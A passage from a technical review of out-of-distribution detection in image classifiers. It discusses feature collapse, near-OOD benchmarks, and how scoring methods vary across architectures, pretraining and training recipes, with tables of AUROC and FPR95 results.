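Feature collapse is the mapping of OOD inputs onto ID features, and losing the cues of a foreign domain is one way it can happen. It can occur with or without neural collapse. A network that maps each class to a single point can still map all unfamiliar inputs elsewhere, so neural collapse doesn't imply feature collapse. Feature collapse can also occur in a network with loose clusters, for example when it maps an image of a wolf into the middle of the dog cluster.

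One proposed safeguard against feature collapse is to make the encoder f preserve distances. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* aims for

K_L × d_I(x_1, x_2) ≤ d_F(f(x_1), f(x_2)) ≤ K_U × d_I(x_1, x_2)

for all inputs x_1 and x_2, where d_I is a distance between inputs, d_F a distance between features, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. This is called a bi-Lipschitz constraint. The lower bound keeps different inputs from sharing a feature. The upper bound keeps small changes to an input from moving its feature far, which would harm generalisation.

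The lower bound also rules out exact neural collapse, because two different photographs of a dog must have different features. The total variance within a class is half the average squared distance between the features of two randomly chosen members, so under the constraint it is at least K_L²/2 times the average squared distance between their inputs. At least in the limit, the constraint therefore conflicts with the geometric detectors, which rely on collapse.

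Researchers enforce the constraint with residual connections, where each layer adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g stretches distances by at most a factor L < 1, the triangle inequality puts the distance between two outputs between 1 − L and 1 + L times the distance between the inputs. Spectral normalisation keeps L small by rescaling each weight matrix according to the most it can stretch a vector. The guarantee weakens with depth because the factors multiply across layers. With L = 0.5 and ten layers, the lower bound is about 0.001 and the upper bound about 58.

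Other papers point out further problems. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that batch normalisation layers in trained ResNets can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12, so it extended spectral normalisation to them. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) argues that it is difficult to choose a suitable d_I for high-dimensional data. In pixel distance, for example, a dog on grass may be closer to a cat on grass than to a dog on snow. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) objects that small constants concentrate all features around their mean and so increase feature collapse. This objection seems weaker, because shrinking all features equally leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged.

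*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* models the density of training features with one Gaussian per class. Averaged over 25 runs, using this density as the score for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with the constraint gave an AUROC of 97.9% on SVHN and 91.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.4% and 89.4% for the softmax entropy of an ordinary network. Both the score and the training differ in this comparison, so it does not isolate the effect of the constraint.

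Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) come closer to isolating it in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a ResNet-18 on handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, and used images of clothing as the OOD set. With the same kind of density score, AUROC was 0.99 with and without spectral normalisation. A VGG-16, which lacks the residual connections the constraint needs, reached 0.93.

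Their alternative scores an earlier layer without changing the network. For each layer, they compute the share of the total variance that lies within classes, and treat a share below 0.2 as a sign of collapse. Among the remaining layers, they pick the one where assigning each image to the nearest class mean is most accurate. With this layer, the VGG-16's AUROC rose from 0.93 to 1.00 and the ResNet-18's stayed at 0.99. The less collapsed layer was therefore at least as good as the last layer here, though the test is limited because clothing is easy to tell from digits.

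Harun and colleagues found the reverse, that more collapsed layers detect better. Both results can hold if the effect of collapse depends on the detection score. The energy score depends on how well the classifier separates the classes, and Harun and colleagues' less collapsed encoder had a higher classification error than their projector (15.5% against 12.6%). Jimenez and Katzfuss choose their layer for its accuracy and then use a density score, which can use the variation that collapse removes.

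### Tightness or the position of OOD features

The evidence favours the conditional reading, in which tighter ID clusters help only if OOD features do not move into them. Wu and colleagues' results with auxiliary OOD images support it most directly, because their clustering loss helped only when combined with the loss that moves OOD features away from the classes. The conditional reading also explains why the tightest projectors were not the best ones, and why center loss could triple the compactness of the clusters without improving AUROC.

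The stronger claim that collapse generally harms detection has less support. The center-loss gap is small, and the single-domain failures occur because the features lose the cues of a foreign domain. Tight clusters accompany that loss but need not cause it. The training images in CIFAR and ImageNet are visually diverse, so the network must represent many more such cues to tell the classes apart.

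NC1 is computed from ID data alone, so it is not enough to determine whether tighter collapse improves detection in a given network. Comparisons across separately trained networks, such as those by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, avoid the confounding with depth, but the networks differ in much more than tightness. A cleaner experiment would train one architecture with several strengths of a clustering penalty, repeat each from several initializations, and report the gap δ and the OOD spread s along with the ID spread σ.

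## New classes that resemble the known ones

Tight clusters help only if unfamiliar inputs land outside them, and inputs from classes that look like the known ones often land inside. These near-OOD inputs are the hardest for detectors built on neural collapse. The extreme case is fine-grained novelty, where a new class differs from a known one only in small details, such as an aircraft model that was missing from an aircraft classifier's training data.

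Input E in the five-point example represents such a class. Its residual of 0.4, cosine of 0.990 and norm of 8.89 are all close to those of the ID input A (0.5, 0.992 and 9.07), so no threshold that allows for ordinary ID variation would flag it.

### How a new class lands on the mean of a known one

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) produced a real case of input E in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and used dogs as the OOD class. The network classified 95% of ID images correctly, but the dog features almost entirely overlapped the cat features in a plot of the two main directions. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

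Dogs share the fur, eyes and legs that set a cat apart from a truck. The training loss only rewards separating the three known classes, so it does little to make the network represent what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Traits that could separate the two, such as muzzle length, also vary a little among cats, and collapse removes such within-class variation.

A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose that one direction of the feature space records muzzle length, with a standard deviation of s for both cats and dogs and an average 3s higher for dogs. Other differences between images add noise with a standard deviation of 1 in the same direction. Even a detector that knew which direction to use would have an AUROC of

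Φ( 3s / √(2s² + 2) )

The AUROC is 93% for s = 1, 58% for s = 0.1, and 50% for s = 0, which is full collapse. If the noise shrank in proportion to s, AUROC would stay at 93%, so partial collapse hurts detection only when it compresses the useful trait more than everything else. Training encourages the network to keep traits that separate the known classes, but it doesn't encourage the network to keep this one.

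### Why moving the threshold does not help

A badly chosen threshold is a milder problem. Suppose ID scores run from 8 to 10 and OOD scores from 1 to 4. A threshold of 0 accepts every input, but AUROC is still 100%, and raising the threshold to 6 removes all the errors.

No cosine threshold works for E. A threshold of 0.991 would accept A and flag E, but it would also flag every ID input more than about 8 degrees from its class weight. The dogs are no easier to detect. If the scores are normal with equal spread, an AUROC of 53.7% means that a threshold accepting 95% of ID inputs also accepts about 93% of the dogs, and a threshold flagging half of the dogs also flags 45% of ID inputs.

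A better score can help if ID and OOD features differ in a way the current score misses. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call the Oracle, directly on ID and OOD features and measured its AUROC on held-out examples. They treat the Oracle's remaining error as irreducible, meaning that no feature-based detector could remove it.

This test covered four ImageNet networks, two ResNets and two vision transformers. One OOD set was ImageNet-OOD, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as 31,807 manually curated images in 637 classes. Even the Oracle could not clearly separate the harder OOD sets from ImageNet.

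"Irreducible" is too strong, because the Oracle is linear. Suppose the ID features form three tight clusters at the corners of a simplex centered at the origin, and the OOD features lie near the origin. The feature norm separates ID from OOD perfectly, but the best linear classifier reaches an AUROC of only about 67%, because any direction that puts two clusters on one side of the origin puts the third on the other.

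Their other finding matters more for subspace detectors. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the best number of principal components, chosen with access to the OOD data, raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the transformers, this removed nearly all of the error that the Oracle showed to be avoidable. But the choice did not transfer to other OOD data. On a ViT-S/16, the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images. The features may therefore contain the useful directions, but ID data alone is not enough to identify them.

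### CIFAR-10 images in a CIFAR-100 network

A standard near-OOD test uses a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 images as the OOD set. CIFAR-100 has many kinds of mammals and vehicles, so most CIFAR-10 images resemble at least one known class. Ben Ammar and colleagues ran the test on a ResNet-18 and on a vision transformer (ViT) that had first been pretrained on ImageNet-21K. These are the AUROC values in percent, with house numbers (SVHN) for comparison:

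| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, SVHN | ViT, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 75.35 | 77.30 | 92.13 |
| Max logit | 75.44 | 77.24 | 92.81 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.85 | 79.96 | 95.42 |
| Residual alone | 45.99 | 72.52 | 94.63 |
| ViM | 67.61 | 86.13 | 94.78 |
| NuSA | 70.32 | 88.44 | 94.50 |
| NECO | 70.26 | 88.57 | 95.17 |

On the ResNet-18, every geometric score in the table except the bare residual does better than the max logit on house numbers, but all of them do worse on CIFAR-10. Ben Ammar and colleagues describe NECO's CIFAR-10 result as slightly worse, but it is 5 points below the max logit. NECO still has the best average over the two OOD sets, entirely because of its result on house numbers.

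The bare residual has an AUROC of 46%, which is worse than chance, so a random CIFAR-10 image had a smaller residual than a random CIFAR-100 test image more often than not. Short features would explain this, as they do for input B. NuSA's AUROC of 70% fits this explanation, since NuSA divides by the length of the feature. Reversing the sign of the residual would raise its AUROC to only 54%.

These results also count against a common argument for residual scores. *CORE* (Yang and colleagues) argues that logit scores miss near-OOD images with confident logits because they ignore everything perpendicular to the class weights. The algebra is correct, but residual scores help only if near-OOD images differ from ID images in the part that the logits ignore. In this ResNet-18, that part contained less usable information than the logits did.

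Not every near-OOD input behaves like E. *BootOOD* assumes that near-OOD inputs tend to fall between class means, as input D does, and D is easy to detect by angle. A wolf that looks half like a fox and half like a dog might land between the fox and dog means. Inputs from a new class with only one close relative among the known classes are more likely to land on that relative's mean.

### How the ImageNet test sets were built

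Finding new classes for an ImageNet classifier is difficult because its thousand classes cover so much of what people photograph. Several older test sets use images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection, on the assumption that any class outside the thousand is new. *In or Out?* found that this is often false. Both collections take their classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree, and a class from the larger collection can be a special case of one of the thousand, as bobwhite quail is of quail.

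An image can also contain a known object by accident, such as a plate next to a table knife. In the hand-checked samples of 400 images per test set, the researchers found these shares with an ImageNet object:

| Test set | Images with an ImageNet object |
| --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
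| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Benchmarks penalise good detectors when an out-of-distribution image also contains an object from a known class. In one example, a vision transformer recognised oranges in the background of a photograph of a flying fox and accepted the image as in-distribution, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the image for a squirrel monkey with low confidence, so its flag counted as correct.

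SSB-hard is therefore a flawed near-OOD set, although it was designed with more care than most. *Open-Set Recognition* describes how it was built from a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes, including all of ImageNet's. Of the classes not in ImageNet, 1,000 that are close in meaning to the ImageNet classes became SSB-hard, and 1,000 that are distant became SSB-easy. The version of SSB-hard in the OpenOOD benchmark has 980 classes. Choosing classes for closeness in meaning makes accidental overlap more likely, as with the rainbow lorikeet, which belongs to ImageNet's lorikeet class.

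The overlap makes AUROC on SSB-hard harder to interpret. If a detector ranked every truly new image as less familiar than every ImageNet image, and treated the 41.6% of images with ImageNet objects like ordinary ImageNet images, its AUROC would be 58.4% × 1 + 41.6% × 0.5, or about 79%. A detector can score higher only if it ranks many images with ImageNet objects as unfamiliar.

The set is still hard without those images. On the sample of 400, the FPR95 of a ResNet-50's softmax confidence fell only from 90.1% to 81.2%.

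Of NINCO's 64 classes, 35 come from the Species collection and the rest from food, object and scene datasets and the web. The researchers excluded any class that fits even one keyword of an ImageNet class. For example, they rejected the Sumatran orangutan because "orangutan" is a keyword of an ImageNet class, although that class's Latin name refers only to the Bornean species. They also dropped doubtful cases when they inspected the images.

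NINCO reports results for each class separately, which shows where detectors fail. The best detector in *In or Out?*, the Mahalanobis score on a pretrained ViT, had these FPR95 values on some of the hardest classes:

| New class | ImageNet class it resembles | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% |
| Donut | Bagel | 84% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% |
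| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% |

The threshold accepts 95% of ImageNet images, and the detector accepts fur seals at a higher rate. The photographs contain enough information to tell fur seals from sea lions. A ViT trained to classify all of ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, labelled 92% of the fur seal photographs as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions.

### NCI on near and far ImageNet sets

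The ImageNet average that Liu and Qin report for NCI on a ResNet-50 hides a wide gap between near and far sets. These are the AUROC values, in percent, on the two near sets and on iNaturalist:

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 72.09 | 79.95 | 88.41 |
| Mahalanobis | 43.92 | 55.41 | 61.82 |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.57 | 79.64 | 86.41 |
| NCI without the norm term | 66.81 | 80.20 | 92.67 |
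| NCI | 73.90 | 83.46 | 96.95 |
| SCALE | 77.34 | 85.37 | 98.02 |

NCI beats softmax confidence by 8.5 points on iNaturalist but by only 1.8 on SSB-hard. Without the norm term, NCI is 5 points worse than softmax confidence on SSB-hard. The features of images from similar classes point in much the same direction as those of the known class, as E does, but many must be shorter, since the norm term adds 7 points.

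The Mahalanobis figures come from OpenOOD's implementation and probably understate the method's performance. Every score in the table does much worse on SSB-hard than on iNaturalist, partly because SSB-hard has flaws, including overlap with the known classes. NINCO doesn't have this overlap, so it is a fairer near-OOD test. The best result on it is 85%.

### More accurate classifiers

Training a better classifier is one way to improve near-OOD detection. *Open-Set Recognition* measured the correlation between classification accuracy and the AUROC for unseen classes. It was 0.95 on small benchmarks. Across ImageNet architectures, it was 0.88 for SSB-hard and 0.63 for SSB-easy, and within the ResNet family it was about 1 for both.

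The paper attributes this to calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. It argues that more accurate networks should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a better sign of a new class. But calibration describes only ID inputs, so a perfectly calibrated classifier of sea lions and trucks could still be certain that a fur seal is a sea lion. A likelier reason is that telling many similar classes apart requires finer features, some of which also help detect new classes.

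Better scores and training methods have brought modest gains. On CIFAR-100, *BootOOD* reaches a near-OOD AUROC of 83.1%, only about 3 points above softmax confidence on a standard network. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, SCALE averages 81.4% over SSB-hard and NINCO, about 5 points above softmax confidence.

### Whether pretraining solves the problem

Pretraining on a large dataset improves detection far more. In the CIFAR-100 test, the pretrained ViT reached 95.17% with NECO and 95.42% with the Mahalanobis score. The residual, which was worse than chance on the ResNet-18, reached 94.63%.

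Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) had already reported a similar gain in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K and used the Mahalanobis score. This raised the best result on this task from about 85% to 95.5% with a ViT-B/16, and to 96.2% with a version that starts with ResNet layers. They also did a slightly easier form of the task by hand, picking out the CIFAR-10 images in a mixture of both sets, and estimated human performance at 96%.

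Pretraining on ImageNet-21K does not by itself guarantee success. BiT, a ResNet pretrained on the same images, reached 81.7% in a small version and 90.1% in a larger one. The effect of architecture is hard to separate from the effects of size and training recipe.

A more serious objection is that the new classes may not be new to the network. CIFAR-10 contains airplanes, dogs and trucks, and so does ImageNet-21K. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K has learned to tell these apart from thousands of other classes, and it may keep some of that ability after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. The test then measures how much of that ability remains, which is weak evidence of how well the network would detect a product or a disease that nobody had photographed at the time of pretraining. The same objection applies to SSB-hard, whose classes all come from ImageNet-21K. *Open-Set Recognition* makes this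 point about its own ViT result, which was unusually good given the network's accuracy.

Pretraining labels also matter. Fort and colleagues compared a ViT pretrained without labels with one pretrained with them, and stopped fine-tuning the second early so that both had about the same CIFAR-100 accuracy. The first reached an AUROC of 88.8% and the second 93.1%. Both beat the earlier best of 85%, so pretraining helps even without class labels. Overlap could still contribute to this gain, because the unlabelled images may include the new classes.

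*In or Out?* tests the objection more directly by dividing NINCO's classes into those that overlap with ImageNet-21K and those that do not. If overlap explained the gain, pretraining should help mainly on the overlapping classes. These are the average FPR95 values, in percent, of the Mahalanobis score for five architectures with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining:

| Network | New classes, not pretrained | New classes, pretrained | Overlapping classes, not pretrained | Overlapping classes, pretrained |
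| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 56.6 | 31.7 | 60.6 | 26.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 59.3 | 31.0 | 66.8 | 52.6 |
| SwinV2-B | 58.9 | 40.1 | 64.7 | 66.5 |
| DeiT3-B | 59.3 | 43.0 | 64.8 | 55.7 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 52.1 | 48.6 | 64.2 | 65.3 |

Pretraining improved detection of the truly new classes in all five networks, and in four of them it helped more on these than on the overlapping classes. This is good evidence that the gain doesn't come only from having seen the test classes in pretraining. It isn't conclusive, because the two groups differ in difficulty and size (one has 9 classes and the other 55), and a new class may still have close relatives in ImageNet-21K. Overlap doesn't guarantee detection either. ImageNet-21K has a fur seal class, but the pretrained ViT still accepted 98% of the fur seals after fine-tuning.

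The CIFAR-100 results are still hard to interpret because this test has no comparable group of truly new classes. But Fort and colleagues show that much of the remaining error comes from not knowing which differences matter. When they gave a simple classifier the pretrained features and one labelled image from each new class, AUROC rose from 96% to 98.7%.

Larger models have not closed the gap. Li and colleagues tested twelve models of different sizes and pretraining methods on ImageNet-OOD, up to the largest DINOv2 transformer, ViT-G/14. With ViT-G/14 features, the Oracle had an error of more than 5%, and the best of six standard scores performed much worse than the Oracle.

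### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived. They argue that feature scores measure whether an input's features are far from the training features, and logit scores measure whether the network is unsure which known label to assign, but a detector should estimate whether the input comes from a different distribution. An ordinary ID image can be ambiguous, and a fur seal can look to the network exactly like a sea lion that it classifies confidently.

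Bayes' rule makes the point precise. The odds that an input x is OOD are

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [ p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID) ] × [ P(OOD) / P(ID) ]

ID training data gives information only about p(x | ID), so any score built from ID data alone relies on an implicit assumption about where OOD inputs lie. The residual relies on their features leaving the class-mean subspace, and the norm relies on their features being short. Input E violates both assumptions because its features stay in the subspace and are not short.

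This shows that no such score can be best for every OOD set, but a score can still be useful. Suppose that ID inputs are normally distributed around 0 and OOD inputs around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal score is −x, with an AUROC of 92%. A perfect density model of the ID data ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and gets 86%. If the OOD inputs are centred on −2 instead, the AUROC of −x drops to 8%, while the density model stays at 86%. The density model is therefore the better choice when we don't know which OOD inputs to expect.

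Some of the experimental evidence for the argument is also weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues report that logit scores do no better than chance on the "striped" class of the Textures dataset. *In or Out?* points out that many of these images show zebras, an ImageNet class, so accepting them is correct. Another test by Li and colleagues avoids this problem. When the ID images were ImageNet photographs with several valid labels, the AUROC of the logit scores against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. These photographs are ambiguous but familiar, and the logit scores confuse ambiguity with unfamiliarity.

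The usual remedies work only partly. Li and colleagues found that combining feature and logit scores, as ViM does, helped on only some networks and OOD sets. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes, which a useful classifier should still recognise.

The most direct remedy is to add an "other" class and train it on real OOD examples. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 had two known classes, keyboard and porcupine, and an "other" class trained on cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

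## How the scores change with architecture, pretraining and training recipe

A score that works on one network can fail on another, as the residual did on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18. The same happens on ImageNet. Liu and Qin tested five scores on three ImageNet classifiers: a ResNet-50, a ViT-B/16 and Swin v2, another vision transformer. These are the average AUROC values, in percent, over the same five OOD sets:

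| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | 82.55 | 91.44 | 75.88 |
| ViM | 84.44 | 93.31 | 75.76 |
| ASH | 88.71 | 93.14 | 56.57 |
| SCALE | 90.28 | 94.09 | 76.71 |
| NCI | 88.56 | 93.64 | 80.97 |

SCALE leads on the first two networks and NCI on the third. From the ViT to the Swin v2, NCI loses 12.7 points and ASH loses 36.6, which leaves ASH not far above chance. The Swin v2 is slightly more accurate than the ViT (82.9% against 81.1%), so poor classification does not explain the drops.

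The design of ASH suggests one cause. Its most common version multiplies the large activations by e^(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the sum of all the activations and s₂ the sum of those it keeps. In a ResNet, s₁ is at least s₂ because activations are never negative, but transformer activations can be negative, which can make s₁ smaller than s₂. If only the largest activation is kept, the feature (3, 1, 2, 1) gets a factor of e^(7/3), or 10.3, while (3, 1, −2, −1) gets e^(1/3), or 1.4. This can't be the whole explanation, because ViT features also contain negative values and ASH works well on the ViT.

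Ben Ammar and colleagues found an even larger gap. This version of ASH had an average AUROC of 92.9% on their ViT but 27.7% on a SwinV2, where it usually ranked an OOD image as more familiar than an ID one. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the SwinV2 figure to 72.3%, but a user without OOD data has no way to know that the sign is wrong.

NECO's average AUROC also varied between transformers, from 94.1% on the ViT to 80.6% on the SwinV2 and 77.4% on DeiT-B/16, which is built like ViT-B but trained differently. On DeiT, NECO had the lowest FPR95 of the fourteen scores (63.9%), but its AUROC was below that of softmax confidence (79.1%) and the Mahalanobis score (81.6%). Without the max logit, the NECO ratio reached an AUROC of only 60.1%.

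Ben Ammar and colleagues conjecture that the cause is distillation, in which a network learns partly from the predictions of another trained network, because it may hinder collapse. The subspace also seems to have contributed little, since the best number of principal components for three of the five OOD sets was between 670 and 730, out of 768 dimensions. With so many directions included, the ratio is close to 1 for almost any input, so multiplying it by the max logit gives little more than the max logit, which reached 75.9% alone. The comparison with the ViT is also uneven, because the ViT received images 384 pixels wide and the other two received images 224 pixels wide.

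### Twenty-two scores on two kinds of network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier asked whether some measurable property of a trained network predicts which scores will suit it. In the revised version of their study, they tested 22 scores, half computed from logits or softmax probabilities and half from features, on 280 VGG-13 convolutional networks trained from scratch and 40 fine-tuned ViTs. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the CIFAR-100 images sorted into 20 broader classes, and TinyImageNet. The VGG-13 networks were trained with ordinary cross-entropy, with an extra output for confidence, or with an option to abstain.

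A clustering algorithm sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far groups, using four measures of distance between image sets in CLIP's feature space. The groups depend on the training set. For example, images of house numbers move from the mid group to the far group when the training set is TinyImageNet.

Their main metric is AUGRC (area under the generalized risk-coverage curve). It is the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over thresholds that accept anything from none to all of the inputs, so lower is better. An accepted OOD input counts as wrong. In the OOD tests, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier left out ID images that the network misclassified, and AUGRC then ranks scores exactly as AUROC does. To see why, let q be the share of OOD inputs and use the score of a random input as the threshold. A second random input adds to the errors if it is OOD and scores higher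 than the first. When both are OOD, this happens half the time, and when the first is ID, it happens with chance 1 − AUROC. Therefore

AUGRC = q²/2 + q(1−q)(1 − AUROC)

and only the AUROC depends on the detector.

In each setting, they ranked the scores and used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance. They then compared the scores in pairs to find a leading group whose members did not differ significantly. They did not adjust the pairwise tests for the large number of comparisons. An adjustment can only enlarge the groups, so every score in a group would stay there, but some scores left out might belong there too.

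These scores appeared most often in the leading groups:

| OOD group | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near | Energy, max logit, NNGuide | No clear leader; PCA reconstruction error, ViM and max logit among others |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | ViM, residual, pNML |

NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a factor that is large when the nearest training features point in the same direction as the input's features and have high energy scores. PCA reconstruction error is similar to the residual score, and the kernel version first transforms the features nonlinearly. The study groups pNML with the scores based on logits and softmax probabilities.

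On VGG-13, geometric scores overtake logit scores as the OOD images become less like the training images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that feature length explains this. A far-OOD image with an unusually long feature gets large logits even if the feature doesn't point towards any class, while CTM ignores length. This is consistent with OOD features being shorter on average, since a minority of long ones is enough to harm a logit score.

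### Collapse measurements as a guide

The fine-tuned ViTs were less collapsed than the VGG-13 networks, especially in the alignment of class weights with class means (NC3). Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured this alignment by scaling the matrix of class weights and the matrix of centred class means to length 1 and taking the squared distance between them. This self-duality gap equals 2 − 2 × cosine, where the cosine treats each matrix as one long vector. Depending on the training set, the gap was 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 (cosines of 0.98 to 0.94) and 0.85 to 1.27 for the ViTs (cosines of 0.57 to 0.37).

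Cluster tightness differed less. The ratio of within-class to between-class spread was about 1.5 times as large in the ViTs on three of the training sets, but 18 times as large on TinyImageNet. The weak alignment probably matters more for the choice of score, because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compute CTM with the class weights. On these ViTs, CTM therefore compares a feature with a direction well away from the class mean. The residual does not depend on this alignment.

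Ben Ammar and colleagues found stronger collapse (lower values on their collapse measures) in a ViT than in a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets, so ViTs do not always collapse less. The group that found less collapse in ViTs compared different networks with different training.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether networks that differ more in collapse also rank the detection scores more differently. For pairs of trained networks, they computed how much the two networks differed on eight measures of collapse and how much their score rankings differed. The correlation between these differences was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.37 for the three VGG-13 training methods and 0.70 for the ViTs (p ≤ 0.002 for each).

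The training data and method influence both collapse and the rankings, so the correlations do not show that collapse determines the rankings. In three of the four cases, the most informative measure was how far the cosines between weight vectors were from −1/(C−1). In VGG-13 this distance averaged 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on CIFAR-100, so it partly reflects which training set was used. All four correlations remained significant, at 0.32 to 0.59, after controlling for classification performance, and three remained significant after also controlling for the training set. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier leave to future work the causal test, which would deliberately vary the degree of collapse.

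A correlation can still be useful for prediction. For each score, a small logistic model trained on the VGG-13 results predicts from the eight measures whether the score will be in the leading group. Applied to 56 ResNet-18 networks, these models gave a shortlist of about 8 of the 22 scores for each network. The regret of a shortlist is the AUGRC of its best member minus the AUGRC of the best of all 22 scores. The table compares the average regret of these shortlists with that of CTM, the strongest single score, and that of random shortlists of the same size.

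| Choice | Near | Mid | Far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always CTM | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlist lowers regret by 55%, 75% and 80% compared with CTM on near, mid and far OOD sets. Much of this gain comes from trying eight scores instead of one, since even a random shortlist does better than CTM. Compared with random shortlists, the predicted shortlist lowers regret by 36% on near and mid OOD sets and 65% on far ones. A user also has to pick one score from the shortlist or combine several, and the regret does not include the performance lost by picking badly.

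The predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones on 47 ImageNet models and on the fine-tuned ViTs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the measures work well for choosing scores only between closely related convolutional networks. Mahalanobis++ was most often the best score on ImageNet (34% of comparisons), but it rarely made the leading groups on the smaller training sets.

Reconstructing each feature from only the main directions of the training features can improve the scores, but the most useful version depended on the network. On VGG-13, directions computed from all classes improved CTM, fDBD and NNGuide in 70 to 80% of comparisons, while directions computed from the predicted class alone made CTM significantly worse. On the ViTs, the largest gain came from applying the class-specific version to a gradient-based score.

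### Fifty-six ways to train a ResNet-50

The ranking of scores can also change when the architecture, classes and OOD set stay the same. With an ImageNet ResNet-50 and iNaturalist images, Ben Ammar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 50.9% for the energy score and 30.1% for ReAct, while Liu and Qin measured 90.6% and 96.3%. The results for softmax confidence differed much less (84.4% and 88.4%). The energy score has no settings to tune, so the two groups presumably used networks with different weights.

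Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, collected 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet, and ran 21 post-hoc scores on eight OOD sets. The sets ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

Detection improved with classification accuracy only among networks less accurate than the original ResNet-50 (76.2%), where the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Above that level the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08), and over all the networks it was 0.04. Most of the less accurate networks had adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network), which lowers accuracy, so the safest conclusion is that accuracy is a poor predictor of detection when the architecture is fixed. *Open-Set Recognition* found strong correlations by comparing networks of different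 architectures and sizes, and these may not hold within a single architecture.

OOD detection is linked to ID accuracy partly because of the ID images that the network misclassifies. Krumpl and colleagues found that softmax confidence separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. The GRAM score, which compares the statistics of activations in several layers with those seen in training, reached 89.7% in both cases.

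The type of OOD set accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC and the interaction between network and score for 21%, each far more than the network or the score alone. An interaction means that a score does better or worse on a particular network than the averages for that score and that network would suggest. Without the near-OOD sets, on which every score performs poorly, the interaction's share rose to 33%.

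Some popular training recipes make detection much worse. For five of the networks, the table gives accuracy, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and FPR95 averaged over the scores and OOD sets, all in percent.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Confidence gap | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 76.19 | 3.62 | 42.05 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 1.88 | 40.78 |
| RegMixup | 76.69 | 2.94 | 45.87 |
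| MixUp | 77.55 | 20.40 | 52.89 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 18.79 | 58.89 |

MixUp and CutMix raise accuracy but harm out-of-distribution detection. MixUp blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, while CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and divides the label by area. AugMix, which blends altered copies of a single image and keeps its label, slightly improves detection. RegMixup trains on mixed images in addition to the ordinary ones and harms detection only a little. The harm therefore seems more likely to come from mixed labels than from altered images, although the recipes also differ in other ways.

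Label smoothing, another common ingredient, probably works in a similar way. It lowers the target probability of the correct class to about 0.9 and divides the rest among all the classes. With 1,000 classes, the targets are 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by

log(0.9001 / 0.0001) ≈ 9.1

and a larger gap raises it again. Ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a larger gap, so a clear photograph can end up with much larger logits than a poor one. Label smoothing removes that incentive. Recipes usually combine it with MixUp, CutMix and longer training, as the second TorchVision recipe for ResNet-50 does, so its separate effect is hard to isolate.

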